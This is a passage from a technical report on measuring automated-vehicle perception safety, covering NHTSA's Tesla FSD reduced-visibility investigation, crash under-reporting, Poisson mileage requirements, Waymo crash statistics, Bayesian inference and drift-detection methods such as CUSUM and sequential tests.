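When the preliminary stage closed on 18 March 2026, there were nine incidents, all crashes, with one death and one injury. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system had failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings where the system again did not detect the conditions or warned too late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a lead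 vehicle in its path or never detected it.

Tesla told investigators that the detector update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time. That is a modest result, since the estimate is Tesla's own and the update would not necessarily have prevented those incidents. NHTSA also noted that Tesla had publicly stated in April 2025 that a new capability, "direct photon counting", eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the detector update or which cars had it.

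The case moved up to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on the same day in March. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA wrote that it is concerned about both the original detector and the updated one. The agency also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

The agency has not found that the cars have a defect, and its letters still refer to an "alleged defect". An engineering analysis is the last investigative stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026).

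### The questions NHTSA put to Tesla in July

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. Several items in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) cover the figures needed to judge a degradation detector.

| What the agency requested | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Correct and incorrect results, positive and negative, for two detector versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker" | Gives sensitivity and specificity on Tesla's own data |
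| The number of training and test examples with fog, glare or dust | Shows whether the detectors learned from conditions like those in the crashes |
| Times from the first appearance of an obscurity to its recognition, the alert and the handover | Gives the driver's warning time |
| Reduced visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise | Identifies gaps that a count of alerts would leave out |
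| Changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and any effect on missed detections | Shows whether Tesla traded one error for the other |
| Monthly mileage by driving mode since July 2024 | Provides exposure for a crash rate |

The mileage request doesn't require Tesla to separate miles in fog or glare from miles in clear weather, so Tesla's answer can't give a crash rate for the conditions under investigation. The requested mileage also starts after the fatal crash.

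Another request concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. An indicator that counts alerts would stay the same even if drivers noticed fewer of them. A developer could detect that drop by also recording how quickly drivers respond.

The agency also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, but the letter doesn't describe what the document contains.

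All the answers were originally due on 12 August. On 5 August Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, including those on the individual crashes, the radar document and photon counting. NHTSA agreed the next day, and its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) set a new deadline of 23 September for those eight. The detector's error counts and the warning times were still due on 12 August.

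The public may never see those figures. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that disclosing marked parts of its first response would help competitors, and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. Tesla requested confidentiality for all of a later response, recorded in NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), so that response has no public version. Although companies do have trade secrets to protect, this confidentiality means outsiders know about the crashes but not the detector's measured performance.

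### Self-checks that fail along with the cameras

In the crashes the agency describes, the degradation detector often gave no useful warning when one was most needed. It relied on the same camera images as the object detector. If dust hides the vehicle ahead and the degradation detector has not learned to recognise dust, the log will contain neither a vehicle nor a fault. Such a drive would score well on an indicator based on degraded minutes.

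A more sensitive threshold would catch more of these cases, but it would also produce more warnings on harmless roads, and drivers may learn to ignore them. A developer can avoid part of that trade-off by adding evidence from other sources. For example, a lead vehicle's track might end in open view while the car is driving into a low sun. Neither event is alarming alone, but together they justify saving the recording, even if the self-check found nothing wrong. This would catch only vehicles that FSD detected and then lost, but fitting radar to some of the cars could reveal others that it never detected.

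### Crashes missing from the company's own count

The investigation also exposed a weakness in lagging indicators. Tesla described limitations in its internal data and labelling that prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting over parts of the period. A better degradation detector would not fix this problem, because it arises when the company sorts its records after the drive.

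To count a crash of this kind, a company must establish that a crash happened, that the system was engaged and that visibility was poor. If its records correctly capture each fact in 80 percent of cases, independently of the others, a search will find only 51 percent of the crashes. An indicator with a threshold of ten crashes would then not be triggered until about 20 had occurred.

Late reports have a similar effect until they arrive. The regulator received the report of the fatal November 2023 crash seven months after it happened, so the official count in spring 2024 did not include the crash. In August 2025 the agency opened a separate audit because numerous Tesla crash reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. The order had required most of these reports within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash, according to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing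 General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025).

The two weaknesses can also make each other worse. If a company searches its crash records only for crashes in which the car logged degraded visibility, it will miss every crash in which the degradation detector failed. The definition in the July 2026 request avoids this problem by including poor visibility that the vehicle detected, that a later assessment identified or that a customer alleged. It also counts FSD as involved if it was engaged at any time from 15 seconds before the crash. A company could use the same definition for its own indicator.

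## How much driving it takes to measure a rare failure rate

Even if a company records every crash correctly, a small number of crashes is hard to interpret. Raw counts can mislead when a fleet grows. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that the robotaxi company Waymo had three times as many crashes in Los Angeles as before, while its crash rate per mile fell. Dividing crashes by miles driven corrects for growth but not for chance, which affects the rate most when crashes are rare.

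### Counts that vary by chance

The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution. It assumes that events happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ events per kilometre and the fleet drives T kilometres, the expected number of events is μ = λT. The probability of exactly k events is:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* uses a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres as an example. A fleet that exactly meets this budget would average half an incident over 50 million kilometres. It has a 39 percent chance of at least one incident in that distance, a 9 percent chance of at least two and a 1.4 percent chance of at least three. One incident by then is therefore little evidence that the fleet is exceeding its budget, but three would be hard to explain by chance.

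### What a clean record shows

A fleet with no events can rule out the rates that would have made a clean record unlikely. The chance of no events in T kilometres is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5 percent gives λT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is:

λ = 3/T

If a fleet drives 3 million kilometres without an event, the 95% upper confidence limit on its event rate is one per million kilometres, or 3/T, where T is the distance driven. The limit rises to 4.74/T after one event, 6.30/T after two and 7.75/T after three.

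In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to road deaths. They started from the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance that automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. Ladkin (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that aerospace researchers had made the same underlying argument almost 25 years earlier.

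Waymo's fleet has now driven about that distance. The city totals Waymo publishes add up to 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from 220.6 million through March. The fleet therefore drove about 51 million miles in one quarter, or 3.9 million a week. At that pace it would have passed 275 million miles in early July.

That does not show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. With one death, the same claim takes 435 million miles, and with two, 578 million. The other claims that Kalra and Paddock examined require even more driving. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 43 years at Waymo's pace. Showing that a fleet with a death rate 20 percent below the human one is safer would take 11 billion miles, or 56 years.

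The human benchmark is uncertain too. Americans had 1.73 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. The rate was 1.12 in 2015, according to Kalra (2017) in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*. Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people and those deaths are not independent. The objection is correct, but with the 2015 figures it raises the required distance only from 267 to 292 million miles.

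The choice of roads may matter more. The national rate includes rural highways, but analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the company's California miles carry no passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so its injury rate per mile would be somewhat lower even if it crashed as often as a human driver. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the human baseline varies a good deal with conditions, which gives companies an incentive to pick a flattering one.

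The evidence is much stronger for less severe outcomes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than its human benchmark predicts, a 95 percent reduction. That implies about three crashes, compared with 58 predicted by the benchmark. The upper limit for three events is 7.75, so a true rate above 13 percent of the benchmark would be unlikely to produce so few crashes. An independent study of crashes in general found 1.28 per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate in that study is based on roughly 64 crashes, enough to make it fairly precise.

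### Detecting a doubled rate

A safety performance indicator is usually meant to detect when a rate has risen above its threshold. The developer can make two kinds of mistake. A *false alarm* occurs when the count is high by chance although the rate is normal, and a miss occurs when the rate has risen but the test raises no alarm. The *power* of a test is its probability of detecting a real rise, so a test with 80 percent power misses one real rise in five.

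Suppose the developer accepts a false alarm probability of at most 5 percent. For a given distance, they calculate the expected number of events at the normal rate. They then add up Poisson probabilities to find the alarm threshold, which is the lowest count with at most a 5 percent chance of being reached or exceeded at that rate. Repeating the sum for the same threshold with twice the expected number of events gives the power to detect a doubled rate.

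| Expected events at the normal rate | Alarm at | False alarm probability | Power if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 or more | 1.9% | 14% |
| 3 | 7 or more | 3.4% | 39% |
| 5 | 10 or more | 3.2% | 54% |
| 9.1 | 15 or more | 4.5% | 80% |
| 20 | 29 or more | 3.4% | 97% |

The developer therefore needs enough driving for about nine events at the normal rate. Approximating the Poisson distribution with a bell curve, a common shortcut, gives eight. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two other groups for using this approximation, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism doesn't apply to the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without a bell curve. It matters little for their 11 billion miles, because a fleet would have about 100 deaths over that distance.

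Larger increases take much less driving to detect. Detecting a 50% increase takes enough driving to expect about 30 events at the original rate. Detecting a tripled rate takes about three expected events, and detecting a tenfold increase takes only 0.3, with an alarm at the second event.

The next table gives the distance over which nine events are expected for each of three budgets. The 1,000 cars in the table each drive 200 kilometres a day, and Waymo's whole fleet drove about 900,000 kilometres a day in spring 2026.

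| Budget | Event-free distance that supports it | Distance to detect a doubled rate | Time for 1,000 cars to detect it | Time at Waymo's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 km | 300,000 km | 910,000 km | 5 days | 1 day |
| 1 per million km | 3 million km | 9.1 million km | 46 days | 10 days |
| 1 per 100 million km | 300 million km | 910 million km | 12.5 years | 2.8 years |

A fleet whose rate has doubled will have about 18 events over the distance in the third column. That number is tolerable if the events are late detections but not if they are deaths. A developer who checks the count continuously can often stop earlier, but this requires a different kind of test.

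### Frequent proxies and rare crashes

Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that if near misses, a leading indicator, are much more common than losses, engineers who correct the causes of near misses can build confidence faster than losses occur.

The threshold for the pedestrian indicator described earlier works out to one late detection per 10,000 kilometres. A fleet of 1,000 cars could detect a doubling of that rate in about 11 hours. The same fleet would need 12.5 years to detect collisions at twice the budget behind that threshold, which is one per 100 million kilometres.

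The 11 hours are useful only if the developer was right that one late detection in 10,000 ends in a collision. Only collision data can reveal an error in that estimate. If the true figure is ten times higher, the developer would need 30 million kilometres of driving to find out. The fleet takes 150 days to drive that far, and about three collisions would typically occur in that time. A twofold error could go unnoticed for a decade.

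Waymo's figures show the same tradeoff for real crashes. The counts below, including the 841 fewer injury crashes in Waymo's September summary, are approximate because they come from the company's rounded percentages.

| Type of crash | Waymo's count through June 2026 | Miles per crash | Time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 90 million | 4 years |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 78 | 3.5 million | 8 weeks |
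| Any injury | 185 | 1.5 million | 3 to 4 weeks |

The first row implies that the safer a fleet is, the longer it takes to detect that it has become less safe. If Waymo had serious crashes at the rate of its human benchmark, it could detect a doubling of that rate in about 11 weeks.

Airbag crashes are an imperfect compromise because the counts include crashes regardless of fault, and many have nothing to do with perception. Suppose perception errors contribute to one airbag crash in ten. If those errors double, the total rises by only 10 percent, and detecting that rise takes about 650 expected events instead of the nine needed to detect a doubling. At Waymo's pace, that would take 11 years. Engineers can avoid most of this dilution by reviewing each crash and counting only those with a perception error, provided the recordings show what was there.

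The late-detection count can be diluted in the same way, but at one event per 10,000 kilometres the fleet still needs only 33 days to record 650 events. Explaining the rise is then the harder problem, because a few weeks of bad weather could easily add 10 percent.

### Where the Poisson model breaks down

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo vehicles entered the same freeway construction closure on 5 November 2026. A Poisson test would count this cluster as three independent events, although they probably had one cause.

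In a Poisson process, the variance of the count equals its mean. Clustering makes the variance larger, which statisticians call overdispersion. If events always come in threes, the variance is three times the mean. The test in the earlier table, with 9.1 expected events and an alarm at 15, would then have a false alarm probability of 19 percent instead of 4.5 percent. A record with no events would also give a weaker upper limit on the rate, 9/T instead of 3/T. The developer can count each cluster as a single event, or estimate the extra variance from past weeks and raise the alarm count accordingly. Counting clusters as single events can understate the harm, because three cars in a closure can hurt more people than one.

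A constant rate is a poor description of a fleet that drives in both sunshine and heavy rain. Suppose 5 percent of the driving takes place in heavy rain and produces 20 percent of the events. If the rate in rain doubles, the overall rate rises by 20 percent. Detecting that rise in the total would take about 170 expected events. Detecting the doubling in the rain data alone takes nine events in rain, or about 46 in total, so splitting the data cuts the driving distance needed by almost three quarters.

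Splitting helps only if the developer has chosen the right condition. If the rise affects all driving equally, the total would reveal it after nine events, but the rain data would still take 46. Splitting further into rain at night on unlit roads might leave so few events that even a tripled rate would go unnoticed for months. Koopman and Wagner also warn about campaigns that cover mostly "easy" miles and leave out the risky parts of the ODD. Those miles can't be used to calculate a rate for the missing conditions.

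A safety case may have dozens of indicators, and each condition adds another test. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent false alarm probability, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. Each test then has a 0.25 percent false alarm probability, and detecting a doubled rate takes about 18 expected events instead of nine. A developer could reasonably keep the 5 percent limit for indicators where a false alarm takes up an engineer's afternoon, and use the stricter limit where an alarm would ground the fleet.

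**Unrecorded events.** If the company records only a fraction q of events, the upper limit after a clean record is 3/(qT). For the earlier example of a search that finds 51 percent of relevant crashes, the limit is 5.9/T. Raising that share to 100 percent would almost double the recorded rate even if the driving stayed the same. Human benchmarks also miss events. Kalra and Paddock give 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles but estimate about 103 in total, and for crashes the figures are 190 and 382. A company that records every crash, however minor, will therefore look worse than it is when compared with a benchmark based on police reports.

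Waymo drove its 270 million miles on many versions of its software. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about the current version. Koopman suggests that updates may be weekly.

The fleet currently drives 3.9 million miles a week. If each release were judged only on its own miles, one week without a reported injury would be just enough to show that it is no worse than the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Six weeks without a death would show only that its death rate is at most about 13 per 100 million miles, 12 times the human rate in the RAND calculation. Judging each release only on its own miles is usually too strict, because most updates leave much of the software unchanged. But pooling the miles from all releases assumes that no update made anything worse, which is what the indicator is supposed to check.

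### What prior evidence can buy

Bayesian statistics can combine driving data with what developers already know from simulations, test results and the record of earlier versions. Before the driving, the developer describes what they believe about the failure rate, called the *prior*, and then updates it with the results. This gives a probability that the rate is below a limit, whereas the 3/T rule gives only an upper limit that would rarely be too low.

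A full prior is dangerous because it assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. When failures are rare, the invented details can determine the conclusion.

Zhao, Littlewood, Strigini and others have developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to avoid this. The developer states only what they can defend, and the method finds the most pessimistic prior that is consistent with it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to RAND's example. Their developer aims for a death rate ε that is 100 times better than the human rate p, and has a confidence θ, before any road testing, that the car meets this goal. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is at least:

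θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

This worst case assumes that a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and that a car that misses the goal is only slightly worse than a human driver, which is hardest to detect from a death-free record. The table shows how many death-free miles the developer needs for 95 percent confidence. Zhao and colleagues calculated the first and third rows, and the other two follow from the same formula.

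| Confidence in the goal before driving | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Good prior evidence can therefore replace about three quarters of RAND's 275 million miles. But as the last row shows, a developer who is already 95 percent confident needs no driving at all, so an assessor has to examine where that confidence comes from as carefully as the mileage.

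Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is plausible for a subsystem that monitors the brakes, but less plausible for the claim that a car will detect pedestrians, because a subsystem that stops the car still needs something to detect the person.

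Even with a strong prior, no amount of death-free driving can support a claim of a death rate below the goal ε, because the developer has stated no belief about lower rates. With 90 percent prior confidence, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. The worst case is then a developer whose confidence rested on the car being almost perfect, with a death rate of 1 in 10^15 miles, the lowest that Zhao and colleagues considered possible. A death makes that belief very unlikely. The result depends heavily on this floor, and raising it to 1 in 10^12 reduces the requirement to about 920 million miles.

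Developers can also use the method to carry evidence over to a new software version or a new city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million death-free miles. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, no further driving is needed. If the developer is 99 percent confident, the new version must drive 19 million death-free miles of its own, and at 80 percent confidence it must drive 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the developer had 90 percent confidence that the old version met its goal but has only an indirect reason to trust the new one. Even at 99 percent confidence, Waymo's fleet would need about five weeks to drive the required miles, which is too slow for weekly releases.

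Conservative inference is more practical for the less rare failures that perception indicators measure. Suppose a developer wants to show that at most one pedestrian encounter in 1,000 has a late detection, and is already 90 percent confident that the true rate is at most one in 10,000. The same formula requires about 830 encounters without a late detection, compared with 3,000 under the 3/T rule. A pilot fleet can record either number of encounters in days.

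Those records need enough detail to distinguish types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows or blocks the car's planned movement. In their example, 50,000 decisions include two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", an assessor can't tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such data can produce dangerously optimistic claims. They also acknowledge that successive decisions by one monitor are not independent, so clustering is a problem here too.

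Since nobody can collect enough evidence about deaths before release, developers have to expand in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues that links the size of each stage to how much failure-free driving the evidence so far supports. Koopman and Wagner accept a release with considerable uncertainty if the developer has tested as much as practicable, follows rigorous engineering practice and commits to acting on its indicators. In the early stages, those have to be leading indicators. A pilot fleet of 50 cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, could detect a doubling in the rate of late pedestrian detections in nine days, but would need about 250 years to detect a doubling in the collision rate from one per 100 million kilometres.

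## Detecting a failure rate that changes

The sample sizes in the previous section are for a single test of a rate that stays constant while the developer collects data. In service, the rate can change on any day (engineers call this drift), and the developer doesn't know in advance when to look.

### What changes, and which changes matter

| Source of change | Typical pattern | Useful comparison |
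|---|---|---|
| Season | Returns every year | The same weeks of the previous year |
| New city | A step on the launch date | The new city against the old ones |
| Sensor ageing | A slow rise that differs between cars | Cars grouped by the age of their sensors |
| New kind of road user | A slow rise for one type of object | Encounters split by type of object |
| Software update | A step on the release date | Cars with the old and new versions |

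Some changes alter the images but not the error rate. If the cars start work in a city of red-brick houses, an alarm that compares the statistics of new and old images may go off even if the detector works as well as before. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) criticises such tests as too sensitive because they don't account for the model's performance. They can also be too insensitive. If delivery robots start using the pavement, the average image barely changes, even if the detector misses most of them.

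The error rate can also rise when the detector has not got worse. Suppose it reports one pedestrian in 1,000 late by day and three in 1,000 at night. If the share of encounters at night grows from 20 to 40 percent in winter, the overall rate rises from 1.4 to 1.8 per 1,000. The cars are more dangerous as a result, but retraining the detector on daytime images would not help.

Ageing sensors are easy to overlook in a fleet average. If ten of 1,000 cars have a damaged sensor and 20 times the normal rate of late detections, the fleet's rate rises by only 19 percent. Each of those ten cars would have about four late detections in ten days, compared with 0.2 for a healthy car, so counting late detections separately for each car would quickly reveal the damaged sensors.

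### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

If a developer runs an ordinary 5 percent test every Monday on all the data since launch, the count can cross the limit by chance each time, and one crossing is enough for an alarm. With normally distributed data and a two-sided test, the probability of a false alarm rises from 5 percent for a single test to about 19 percent for ten evenly spaced tests and about 32 percent for 50. Testing only the latest week's data raises the probability of at least one false alarm in a year to 93 percent, because the weekly tests are then independent.

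*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) reports a simulation of a standard confidence bound designed to be wrong 10 percent of the time. The bound met that rate when it was checked once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When it was rechecked as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one error soon passed 10 percent. Dividing the permitted error among the checks restores the guarantee but wastes data. If each check gets half the allowance of the one before, the bound does not tighten as the sample grows.

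### The CUSUM chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is a standard tool for detecting a change at an unknown time. It keeps a running score of how far recent counts exceed what the developer expects. For Poisson counts, Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the update as:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + Y_t − k)

Y_t is the number of events in period t, and C starts at zero. The reference value k lies between the normal mean λ₀ and the raised mean λ₁ that the developer wants to detect:

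k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀)

For example, a pilot fleet of 35 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day would average 0.7 late pedestrian detections a day at the threshold used earlier, one per 10,000 kilometres. To detect a doubling to 1.4, the developer sets k, the amount subtracted each day, to 0.7/ln 2, or 1.01, which rounds to 1. Each day, the developer adds the number of late detections to the score, subtracts 1, and resets the score to zero if it is negative. In this invented run, the rate doubles at the start of day 6, and the chart raises an alarm when the score reaches 6.

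| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late detections | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Chart | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The alarm comes on the eighth day after the change. No single day would have caused concern, since a day with three or more late detections occurs about once a month at the normal rate. The chart also shows roughly when the change happened, because it was last at zero on day 7.

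Two averages describe how well a chart works. The *time to false alarm* is how long the chart runs before raising an alarm if nothing has changed. The *detection delay* is how long the chart takes to raise an alarm after a real change. A higher alarm limit lengthens both. These are the exact averages for the pilot fleet, starting from a score of zero.

| Alarm at | Time to false alarm | Delay if the rate doubles |
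|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47 days | 6.6 days |
| 4 | 106 days | 8.9 days |
| 5 | 225 days | 11.4 days |
| 6 | 461 days | 13.9 days |
| 7 | 930 days | 16.4 days |

Raising the alarm limit by one point roughly doubles the time to a false alarm and adds about two and a half days to the detection delay. That trade is worthwhile when a false alarm grounds the fleet. The chart detects larger changes sooner. With the limit at 6, it takes 37 days to detect a 50 percent rise in the failure rate and 6 days to detect a tripled rate.

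The fixed test from the previous section, with an alarm at 15 events, needs 13 days of this fleet's driving. Repeated on successive 13-day blocks, it would give a false alarm about every 289 days and miss a doubled rate in one block out of five. The CUSUM with an alarm at 6 gives fewer false alarms and can raise an alarm without waiting for a block to end.

A limit copied from a published table has to be used with the alarm rule for which it was calculated. Heidema and colleagues raise the alarm when the score exceeds the limit, but Knoth notes in *Compute ARLs of Poisson CUSUM control charts* that other authors raise it when the score reaches the limit. For the pilot fleet, a limit of 6 gives 930 days between false alarms under the first rule and 461 under the second.

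The normal rate is a bigger source of error. If it is really 0.8 a day instead of 0.7, the time to a false alarm falls from 461 days to 173, and an estimate from 100 days of driving could easily be off by that much. Heidema and colleagues found that when they estimated the normal rate from past data and ignored the uncertainty, 40 to 60 percent of charts gave false alarms more often than intended. They propose a higher limit that guarantees the intended time to a false alarm with a chosen probability. A developer can avoid estimating the normal rate, λ₀, by taking it from the threshold in the safety case, but a fleet that normally does much better than the threshold could then double its failure rate without triggering an alarm. A developer can reasonably run one chart against the threshold and another against the fleet's own record.

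The amount of driving also varies from day to day, so the developer can subtract 1.44 points per 1,000 pedestrian encounters instead of one point per day, and can use a different figure for night or rain.

### Tests that allow continuous looking

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares how well two rates explain the data so far. After N events in t days, the ratio for the pilot fleet is:

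2^N × e^(−0.7t)

Each late detection doubles the ratio, and each day that passes roughly halves it. The ratio behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the rate has doubled. If the rate is normal, the gambler's expected wealth stays at one dollar, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars to one in 20. The developer can therefore check every minute, raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 20, and still have at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the fleet's whole life. A process with this guarantee is called an e-process. Other e-processes combine bets on many possible rates, so the developer needn't guess the size of the change.

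This test is slow to detect a change that follows a long normal period. If the rate doubles on the first day, the gambler needs about 11 days to reach 20 dollars. If it doubles after 100 normal days, the gambler's initial dollar has typically shrunk to less than a billionth of a dollar, and winning it back takes about 80 extra days. The CUSUM avoids this delay by topping up the gambler's wealth to one dollar whenever it falls below that. Its score is the number of doublings above one dollar. But the CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm, and the developer can control only how long that takes on average.

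### Separating harmful from harmless changes

Podkopaev and Ramdas applied tests of this kind to machine-learning models. Their method uses labelled data from before release to calculate an upper bound on the model's normal error rate. After release, it calculates a lower bound on the error rate so far, which stays valid however often it is checked. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance, so a change that barely affects errors causes no alarm. The method does not assume a particular kind of change, but it needs true labels for at least a sample of the data, possibly with a delay.

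One experiment used a small network trained on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on distorted ones with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Shifting the digits sideways was the only distortion that consistently did enough harm to warrant an alarm, although it probably looks the mildest to a person. On small colour photographs with three levels of fog, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. Engineers evidently can't tell from how a recording looks whether a change significantly affects the detector.

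When the error rate can drift, the method tests the average rate since monitoring began, which creates the same problem of long memory. If the limit is 1.5 times the normal rate and the rate doubles after 1,000 good days, the average takes another 1,000 days to reach the limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every moment and acting on the first alarm from any of them. This removes the problem, but it requires more computing and provides a guarantee only on the average time to a false alarm.

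*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) aims to make detection faster. Its method ranks the model's error on each new labelled example against its errors on a set of earlier ones. If nothing has changed, all ranks are equally likely, and the method accumulates evidence that they are not. When the inputs change, it reweights the earlier examples to resemble the new ones and raises an alarm only if the ranks are still uneven. A second monitor checks the inputs alone. If both monitors raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far from the earlier data for reweighting to correct. If only the first does, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

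The comparison of detection delays used three tables of data and a neural network that predicted a number for each row. The two lifetime methods had at most a 1 percent chance of ever giving a false alarm. The two restarting methods were set to run for an average of 20,000 examples before giving a false alarm.

| Labelled examples between change and alarm | WATCH, lifetime | Podkopaev and Ramdas, lifetime | WATCH, restarting | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarting |
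|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast with the lifetime guarantee. With restarting, which suits a fleet better, it was much faster on only one dataset, though it also needed much less computing. Its guarantee holds only if any change depends on which examples came before and not on their order. Earlier versions of the paper left out this condition.

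These delays do not apply to late detections. Each row in the tables gave the monitor a graded measure of error, but a random pedestrian encounter has a one in 1,000 chance of a late detection, so 100 labelled encounters would usually contain none. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay depends inversely on how much the error increases, and even doubling the rate of late detections adds only 0.1 percentage points.

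### Detecting harm without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the true error with an estimate. The method trains a second model to predict where the first will make large errors, uses labelled data to choose a cutoff, and then monitors the share of cases whose predicted error is above it. The second model only has to rank cases roughly, which is easier than predicting the size of each error.

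The false alarm guarantee depends on the assumption that the share of cases the second model wrongly flags is no higher in service than it was in the labelled data. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic tests. The assumption doesn't limit how many large errors the second model fails to flag. The method leaves those errors out of its lower bound, so it can miss a harmful change made up of them.

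The method detected 83 percent of the harmful artificial changes to four datasets, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. Natural changes were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model on census data from each American state in 2014 to predict who earned more than $50,000, then used it in other states and years. The method detected 48 percent of the harmful changes, on average about 430 cases after the change, and only 2 percent of its alarms were false. Those alarms deserve attention, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that no harmful change has occurred, because the method missed about half of them.

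*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models instead, and aims to ignore harmless changes. Its guarantees also hold only under certain assumptions, and its reported detection rate varied noticeably between runs. Both methods could have the same weakness when applied to a car's perception system. If fog hides a pedestrian from the detector, it may also hide her from the model that predicts the detector's errors.

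### A software release as a planned change

The developer knows the date of a software update and can arrange a fair comparison, starting with tests before deployment. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs a candidate version through a fixed set of simulated scenarios and measures collisions and serious injuries before starting driverless operation in a new ODD.

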